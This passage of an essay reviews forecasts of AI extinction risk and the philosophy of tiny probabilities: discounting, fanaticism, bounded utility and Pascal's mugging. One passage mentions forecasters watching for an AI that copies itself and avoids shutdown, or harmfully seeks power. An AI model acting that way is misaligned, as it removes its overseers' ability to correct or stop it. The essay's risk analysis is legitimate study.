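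Voting is an imperfect comparison, because voters know which candidate their vote helps, while safety research might also speed up the development of dangerous systems. If each grant had a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 800 to 80. The drop in risk from 5% to 4% is also invented. If the whole $100 billion programme lowered the risk by only one in a trillion, it would save 0.008 lives in expectation. Its defenders could then justify it only by counting vast numbers of future people, and it would be fair to call their argument a Pascal's mugging.

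### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. The organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so for distant events they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts.

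The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during months of argument, even among the most active participants. This is odd for Bayesians, who should treat the opinion of an equally careful and well-informed person as evidence. If the two groups had averaged their log odds equally, they would have agreed on a probability of about 1.1%.

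Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, since they were unlikely to face the embarrassment of being proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

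The samples were also unrepresentative. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts with settled views would probably be less affected by the wording, but the tournament did not test this.

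Even the superforecasters' figure is far from tiny. A 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

### Newer forecasts

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, the survey asked about extinction or something similar in four ways, and the median answer was 10% for one version and about 5% for the others. Researchers who were alarmed about AI may have been more likely to respond, a bias that Grace and colleagues tried to measure and reduce.

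People who work on these risks give much higher figures. Among 59 leading members of that community in February 2026, the median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is unsurprising, since people who thought the risk was low would probably have chosen other work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates from a broader panel of AI experts, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

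| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who gave these two scenarios equal odds, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at roughly 6%. Someone 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at about 9%. These are not estimates of extinction, which is much harder to bring about. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought AI was less than a fifth as likely to cause extinction as to kill a tenth of humanity.

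Some headline figures are for events far less severe than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or large enough damage to privacy. A high probability of such an event gives very little information about the chance of extinction.

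### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on three standard tests of AI systems and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

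| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will get all four wrong, so the real ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

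The results are also better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about its danger. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median extinction risk from AI of 0.225% by 2100. When they were asked in the survey to assume that AI could replace human labour by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. A superforecaster who had been completely wrong about the pace of AI could therefore still be much less worried than the experts.

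Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so it helps little in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can use a tested theory to calculate the risk from asteroids, but no such theory covers the development and governance of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people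 might trust with a good enough record of past forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any forecasting record could be good enough. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. Each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster got the better score. A forecaster who gave one-in-a-million dangers a 1% probability could therefore go undetected.

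But the number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. If a forecaster gave each of just 300 independent events a 1% chance and none occurred, that would be good evidence, by the rule of thumb for events that have never happened, that the forecaster's estimates were too high. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting bank failures or plane crashes may not carry over to AI.

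They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe in AI's power are drawn to the field and because an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the upper end of the range. The logarithmic score, for example, imposes an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. However, a Bayesian who gives equal odds to a risk of 0.01% and a risk of 1% should use the average, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one. Shrinking the estimates toward a prior cannot settle this, because people disagree about the prior.

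Narayanan and Kapoor's practical worry is that even a 1% risk to billions of people seems to justify drastic measures. Suppose that restricting AI would cost $10 trillion, and that each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million. The restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points. That is one-eightieth of a 10% risk, or about a third of a 0.38% risk. If the risk is 0.1%, even eliminating it would not justify the cost. Published estimates fall on both sides of 0.125%, so the estimate a policymaker uses can determine whether the restriction seems worthwhile.

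A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they are "likely to increase x-risk", as the pair also claim. Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

In "Big Bang, Low Bar", Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the warning, and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence a warning needs to deserve attention. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put it at about one in 100. The engineers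 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Price argues that decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgement whenever doing nothing is one of their options.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that rate. He accepts that a low probability threshold for taking warnings seriously could admit almost any warning if the claimed disaster were big enough, but replies that the claimed odds of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

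This is a strong argument for studying the risk, and it answers the kind of contempt that created the reputation trap around cold fusion. It is a weaker argument for costly restrictions, which could themselves do harm. The reply about claimed odds also depends on who makes the claim, since a mugger could say he has a 10% chance of being honest. Price relies on the expertise of the scientists who give the warning, but he acknowledges that there are leading figures on both sides. Expertise in building AI also may not help much in predicting its effects on the world.

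Yudkowsky's point that high stakes do not make a hypothesis improbable applies here too. Whether people could control a machine much smarter than themselves depends on how the machine works, not on how many people it might kill. Sceptics can answer that many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong. That record is a fair reason for a lower prior, although the observer selection effect makes it weaker evidence.

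People can agree on some precautions without agreeing on the odds. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), Kapoor and others who expect gradual change wrote with forecasters who expect superhuman AI within a few years. Both groups supported independent audits, more openness from developers, and measures to stop AI systems from improving themselves without supervision.

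### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. It asked them to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

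One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would discover that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if AI progressed for years without one.

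Even if people agree on a test, its result might change their probability estimates only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that testers would have a 90% chance of finding such abilities if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it is not.

| | Before the test | Abilities found | Abilities not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.03% |

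Finding the abilities multiplies both groups' odds by 1.5, and not finding them divides both by 4. The worried group's odds therefore remain about 200 times the sceptics' odds either way, and finding the abilities widens the gap between their probabilities in percentage points.

Each group expects its own estimate to stay the same on average, as the asteroid's impact probability did, but expects the other group's estimate to move towards its own. In this example, the sceptics expect the worried group's estimate to fall from 20% to 18.7% on average. The effect in the real study was similar in size. The answer to one of its best questions, due in 2030, should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points.

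Raising the sceptics' probability to 20% would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 200. Eight independent results that each doubled the odds would be enough. The sceptics said they would be moved most by new lethal technologies and by AI systems that harmfully sought power. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or many of the usual measures of its abilities. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also almost no evidence, because hardly anyone expected the systems built so far to cause one.

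Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The rapid gains in autonomy, hacking and AI research that Axios described in September 2026 count against that assumption, though a sceptic can accept them and still expect people to stay in control.

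A smaller disaster might not settle the argument. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would show that AI can do serious harm. But some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before anything worse happened, so two people who agreed on what happened could reasonably change their estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions.

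## The proposal to ignore very small probabilities

In the last section's example, a single grant for AI safety has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing human extinction. Expected value favours the grant, but many people feel that such a small chance should not influence them at all. Some philosophers have turned this feeling into a rule called probability discounting. Under this rule, people making a choice treat any probability below a threshold as zero, whatever is at stake, so Pascal's mugger would get nothing. The opposite extreme is fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance. Both views have consequences that hardly anyone likes.

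### Buffon's threshold and the regulators'

In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in 1713 and suggested a year later that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

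In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed that people may disregard any probability of one in 10,000 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he based this on the observation that a healthy man of 56 gives no thought to dying within the next 24 hours, although the odds against it in mortality tables were only 10,189 to 1. Applying this threshold to the coin game leaves only the first 13 results, so the game is worth about $13.

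The obvious objection is that people often ignore risks they ought to consider. Buffon's man, for example, every morning disregards a danger that adds up to about 3.5% over a year.

Regulators use a similar idea, called *de minimis* after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration tolerates residues of a cancer-causing animal drug in meat if they add no more than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable.

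Expected value can justify these limits without discounting small probabilities, because the harm to each person is no greater than one death. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10 per person, and regulation can easily cost more. The same limit would be much harder to defend for a disaster that kills everyone, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

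### What exactly should people ignore?

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, gives the modern defence of the rule. He argues that people who maximize expected utility will sometimes end up, needlessly and with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Kosonen makes the same point with a story in which Satan offers to flip a coin every fifty years. Heads creates an enormous number of happy planets, and tails causes everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain. The chance of even one head in 20 million visits is one in a googolplex. The prize is large enough that maximizing expected value means accepting every time, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

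The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers a different argument. He reasons that decision theory requires people to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and no practical rule can require infinite precision, so some tolerance around zero must be acceptable. Smith lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. But his argument shows at most that people *may* ignore small probabilities. Someone who chose to count them could still pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game without breaking Smith's rule.

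Discounters must also say what the threshold applies to. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some large number. If the top prize is $20,000, the game is worth about $10,000 on average, yet each result has a probability of about one in 20,000. A discounter using Buffon's threshold would ignore every possible result.

Kosonen distinguishes several versions of the rule, and *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* explains the main ones in plain words.

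| Version | What it ignores | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Each outcome with a probability below the threshold | It can ignore every outcome |
| Lexical | The same outcomes, except to break ties | It can prefer an option that is never better and often worse |
| State | Improbable states of the world | Preferences can run in a circle |
| Tail | The very best and very worst outcomes, up to the threshold at each end | Near the threshold, a minute loss of probability outweighs any gain |

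Adding a tie-breaking rule does not fix the naive version. Suppose two gambles pay nothing if a coin lands tails. On heads, the plain gamble pays $1, and the sweetened gamble pays $1 plus a random number of cents from 1 to 10,000. The sweetened gamble pays more on heads and the same on tails, so it is clearly better. But each of its winning amounts has a probability of one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. A discounter who uses that threshold therefore values the sweetened gamble at nothing and the plain gamble at 50 cents. Since these values are not tied, the tie-breaking rule does not apply, and the discounter prefers the worse gamble.

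State discounting can lead to circular preferences when small risks accumulate. In one example, a ticket will be drawn from 100,000 numbered tickets, and someone offers you a penny to accept death if ticket 1 is drawn, then another penny for ticket 2, and so on. Each extra risk is one in 100,000, so you ignore it and take the penny. After 50,000 pennies you have $500 and a 50% chance of dying. You preferred each step to the one before, but you would reject the final bargain if you compared it directly with your starting point.

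Yoaav Isaacs made a related argument against Smith in 2016. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he concluded Smith's principle, together with a consistency condition Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A discounter can answer the penny example by applying the threshold to the whole series of offers and stopping once the total risk reaches one in 10,000. That is sensible when all the offers are known in advance, but someone who gets them one at a time over a lifetime cannot tell which choices to count as one series.

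Tail discounting handles these cases best, because it removes only the extreme ends of Pruss's game and adds up the chance of dying from all the tickets. But it still needs a sharp threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that if the chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, that prospect is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one life. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise discounting procedure leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

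### Dividing a danger and repeating it

Suppose a dam has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and its engineers list a hundred possible causes, each with a probability of one in 100,000. If they ignore any probability below one in 10,000, they will act on the overall risk but ignore every cause on the list. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that discounting small probabilities cannot avoid this dependence on how people divide up the possibilities. A commenter on the blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* gives a more extreme example, in which an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. The chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

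The best reply is to group possibilities by what people care about. Death from an earthquake and death from a flood are equally bad, so tail discounting counts them together. This handles risks that are divided by cause, but it doesn't settle what period to consider. A daily risk of one in 100,000 becomes a 9.5% risk over 10,000 days, or about 27 years. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt as reducing a person's overall risk, which is not tiny. On this view, wearing a seat belt doesn't commit people to large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast payoff.

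*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive the threshold from the length of a life. Someone who accepted one gamble every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion gambles. If each had a 10<sup>−21</sup> chance of paying off, the chance that none ever did would be 99.9999999998%. The post therefore suggests ignoring gambles that a person should expect to pay off less than once in a lifetime, though it describes this cutoff as too high, since people who followed it would not wear seat belts.

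One reader also objected in the comments that, for someone who expects to live 80 years, a catastrophe that happens every 79.99 years might dominate every decision, while one that happens every 80.01 years would not matter at all. Another reader proposed an "Inverse Lottery" in which 9,999 people each receive $1 and one randomly chosen person pays $20,000. Anyone who follows Buffon would join, and the organizer would make $10,001.

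Versions of discounting that look at the probability of making a difference also have an awkward consequence for groups. If each of 100,000 donors ignores a one-in-10-million chance of making the difference, nobody funds a research programme that would have a one-in-100 chance of preventing extinction. Kosonen discusses letting donors consider the chance that they will make a difference together. A *Summary* of her paper on the far future reports her argument that discounting need not dismiss work to prevent extinction. If the risk of extinction is 5%, it is far above any plausible threshold, so naive and tail discounting count even a small reduction in it.

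### Paying to remove a free sensor

Discounting can also make people pay to avoid information. The dam from the start of this report has a one-in-a-million chance of being about to fail, and its sensor gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. Suppose the engineers ignore probabilities below one in 100,000. They know that if the alarm sounds, their estimate of the risk will rise to about one in 1,000, and they will spend $1 million to lower the reservoir.

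Before the test, however, they ignore the chance of a *true* alarm because it is only about one in a million. They therefore expect the sensor to make them waste about $1,000 on average, and should be willing to pay almost that much to have it removed, even though its expected value is about $8,900. They could also avoid the expense at no cost by leaving the sensor in place and not responding to it.

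*Money-Pump Arguments* describes this kind of mistake, in which people pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) traces the mistake to violating two conditions of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the better option is also better than the same chance of the other, all else being equal. The engineers violate it because they prefer lowering the reservoir once the alarm has sounded, but don't want a 0.1% chance of having to make that choice.

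The engineers could decide beforehand to ignore the alarm and stick to that decision. That would save them from paying to remove the sensor, but they would have to disregard a one-in-1,000 risk, which is large enough to matter under their own rule. If they decided to respond instead, they would be acting on a danger that was small enough to ignore under their rule when they made the plan. Kosonen calls the money pump based on Independence a difficult challenge for discounters. Nobody is trying to exploit the engineers, so their case isn't answered by the reply that people rarely meet anyone clever enough to exploit them in this way.

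People who ignore a one-in-a-million hypothesis must still remember its probability. If they rounded it down to zero, no evidence could ever raise it again. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, warn that this mistake can distort scientific reasoning. Suppose the accepted theories give an observation a probability of one in a billion, while a theory with a prior of one in a million gives it a probability of one half. After the observation, the implausible theory has a probability of 99.8%. A scientist who had dropped it would divide all their confidence among the accepted theories without noticing the mistake.

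Keeping belief separate from action solves this problem in principle. But nobody can track every improbable hypothesis, so discounters still need a way to decide which ones to record.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* bases its case on uncertainty about which model of the probabilities is correct. In one example, a roulette wheel has an equal chance of being fair or of always landing on black, so the probability of red is half of 47.4%, or 23.7%. Such uncertainty is a good reason to distrust precise tiny figures, but accounting for it often *raises* a tiny probability, as the collider calculations showed.

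### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show why rejecting long shots is harder than it looks. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
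|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 50% |
| 9,205 | 10<sup>9,205</sup> | just over 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup> |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. The argument has three steps:

1. Start with any certain good. If a large enough prize can always make up for a slight loss of probability, there is a better prospect with a slightly lower chance of success.
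2. Repeat this until the chance of success is as small as you like. A finite number of steps is enough.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The long shot at the end is therefore better than the certain good at the start.

The conclusion is what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. To avoid it, one must reject either step 1 or step 3. Rejecting step 1 is timidity, which means that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a slight loss of probability. Rejecting step 3 makes preferences intransitive. Some philosophers accept this, but it exposes anyone with such preferences to money pumps.

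A discounter with Buffon's threshold accepts the devil's first 9,205 trades and refuses the next, although it is just as good a bargain as the others. Discounting does end the trading, but only after the person has given up a certain year of life and has a 99.99% chance of dying that night.

Beckstead and Thomas have a second argument against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer offers to change it so that it saves 10,000, except in 1% of runs, when it saves 999. That is clearly better. The next change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the bad runs to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original, although every change was an improvement.

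Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. A reckless person prefers a suitably constructed St. Petersburg game to every prize it could yield. However well the game turns out, they would give up their winnings to play again. They also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as they become increasingly certain that infinite value is impossible.

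People find it hard to grasp huge numbers and naturally suspect that such offers are a trick, so their intuition that recklessness is absurd may be a poor guide here. The problem with the St. Petersburg game remains, however, because it depends on logic rather than on anyone's ability to imagine 10<sup>50,000</sup> years.

### What happens in a distant galaxy

Another argument for fanaticism starts from the idea that distant events should not affect a local choice. In one example, a ticket is drawn from 1,000. On tickets 1 to 998, a galaxy we cannot affect contains 1,000 happy people, and on the other two it is empty. We can create either a million happy people here if one of those 998 tickets is drawn, or 1,000 people here if ticket 999 is drawn. The first option is clearly better.

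Counting both galaxies, however, the better option gives a 99.8% chance of 1,001,000 people, and the worse one gives a 99.9% chance of 1,000. Anyone who judges the local choice on its own must therefore accept the devil's trade, a slightly lower probability in return for a much larger number of people. Repeating that trade leads to fanaticism. The argument relies on a principle called Separability, which requires the ranking of local options to stay the same whatever happens elsewhere.

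*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that Separability cannot be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. Let *W* be a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives, and let *w* be the number it actually creates. An extra coin flip determines the results of two other games, *X* and *Y*.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
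| *X* | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| *Y* | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| *X* + *Y* | 2*w* | 2*w* |

*X* has a one-half chance of 1 life, a one-quarter chance of 3, a one-eighth chance of 7, and so on. It has the same probabilities as *W*, but each outcome has one fewer life, so *W* is better than *X*. *W* is better than *Y* for the same reason. Separability then implies that running *W* both here and in the distant galaxy is better than running *X* here and *Y* there. But both arrangements always create 2*w* lives.

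A fanatic can reply that Separability fails only for gambles with infinitely many possible results. Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many possible results is consistent and still supports fanaticism. Russell reasonably objects that the original appeal of Separability had nothing to do with the number of possible results, so someone who has to abandon the general principle should be less confident in the restricted one.

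### Stochastic dominance and the Indus Valley

Christian Tarsney proposes a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected value. As Russell describes his view, rationality requires only that people avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level.

By itself, this would permit almost anything. But nobody knows how much good or bad there is in the rest of the universe, and this background uncertainty makes stochastic dominance more demanding. Suppose the value of everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed curve from the charity estimates, with a scale of a million lives. Compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-5,000 chance of saving 10,000. Once the background value is added to both options, the gamble is at least as likely as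 the certain option to reach any given total. It therefore dominates, and it also has the higher expected value.

For enormous prizes, however, a gamble dominates the certain life only if its probability is above about 0.7 in a million. Raising the prize further makes no difference. A mugger with a 10<sup>−301</sup> chance of being honest therefore creates no obligation to pay, and nobody had to choose the threshold. But on Tarsney's view refusing isn't better either, because the two options are incomparable. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism. The threshold also depends on background uncertainty about distant events. If that uncertainty were a thousand times wider, the threshold would be a thousand times lower.

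The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses this last fact to argue *for* fanaticism. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism says that a particular long shot is no better than saving one life. Wilkinson adds uncertainty about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know little about. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot stochastically dominates saving the one life, and the opponent must prefer it.

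Suppose the opponent could learn the exact truth about the Indus Valley through years of research. Known facts about the distant past shouldn't affect the choice, so the long shot would again be no better than saving one life, whatever the research revealed. The opponent would know this before starting, yet would still have to prefer the long shot until the research was finished. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

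Russell replies that fanatics make the same mistake. Wilkinson relies on the principle that if an option would not be better whatever you learned, it isn't better now. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two independent St. Petersburg games, one of them sweetened with an extra unit of value. By stochastic dominance, the sweetened game is better. But its payout is always finite, and a fanatic prefers playing the ordinary game to any finite amount. Whatever the fanatic learned about that payout, the sweetened game would no longer be better. So Wilkinson's principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

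Weaker versions of the principle avoid this result, and some of them support fanaticism again. Russell concludes that general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions of them favour it, and declines to choose between the two.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson also considers a difficulty for expected value itself, which is that a theory that impartially adds up the value of all lives might never provide a comparison between two options. One remedy he examines is to replace expected value with a risk-sensitive theory.

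### Putting a limit on value

Bounded utility deals with tiny probabilities without ignoring any of them. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed it in 1728, arguing that a sensible person would get no further pleasure from winning more than 10 or 20 million coins. If the value of a prize stops rising at about $17 million, the St. Petersburg game is worth only $25.

For a simple model with lives, let the value of *N* happy lives be

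$$\frac{N}{N+10\text{ billion}}$$

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A 10<sup>−301</sup> chance of creating any number of lives is then worth less than 10<sup>−301</sup>, while one certain life is worth about 10<sup>−10</sup>. The mugger gets nothing, and no threshold is needed.

The standard axioms also seem to require a limit on value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, those of Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage all imply that utility is bounded. This is awkward for anyone who defends fanaticism by appealing to those axioms. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) avoids the limit by giving up continuity, while *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps a form of continuity and, in finite settings, accepts the limit.

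The drawback of a limit is that very large benefits stop mattering. In the model above, 100 billion lives are worth 0.909, so creating them for certain is better than a 90% chance of creating any larger number. It is hard to see why the hundred-billionth happy life should matter less than the first. Kosonen adds that when the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, theories with a limit can imply that we should choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

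Even with a limit on value, a long shot can have the highest expected value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that past generations were extremely happy, but can't quite rule out that a conspiracy invented this past. Suppose there have been 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives, so that one more adds only about 10<sup>−30</sup> in value. Giving a million people a benefit worth one happy life each then adds about 10<sup>−24</sup>. If the conspiracy theory is true, the world is far from the limit, and giving one person that benefit adds about 10<sup>−10</sup>. Even if the theory has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, a plan that helps one person if it is true has 100,000 times the expected value of a plan that almost certainly helps a million.

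Russell describes how giving each region of the universe its own limit on value would make events in distant galaxies irrelevant again. But once a region reaches its limit, no number of additional happy people there could make up for a large loss elsewhere.

### Which principle to give up

Every position in this debate abandons something that most people find compelling.

| Position | What it gives up |
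|---|---|
| Naive or lexical discounting | Preferring an option that is never worse and often better |
| State discounting | Either that same preference for never-worse options, or consistent rankings |
| Tail discounting | Independence, and with it the rule that free information never hurts |
| Fanaticism | Continuity, Separability in general, and the rule that no gamble is better than all its possible results |
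| A limit on total value | The irrelevance of distant galaxies |
| A separate limit for each region | The ability to make up for a loss in one place with gains in another |
| Stochastic dominance alone | The ability to compare most risky options, as well as Separability |
| Intransitive preferences | The rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C |

Someone who cannot decide between these positions might spread their confidence over several of them, but Beckstead and Thomas show that this can lead back to fanaticism. Suppose a person thinks bounded utility is 99% likely to be right and unbounded utility 1% likely, and combines the two in a sum weighted by those probabilities. The bounded part has a limit, but the unbounded part, even with a weight of 1%, grows without end as the prize grows. A large enough promised prize will therefore determine the person's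 choice, although they are almost sure that it should not.

A person could follow only the theory they find most probable. They would then refuse the mugger, but they would also ignore every theory they consider less likely, including one with a 49% chance of being right.
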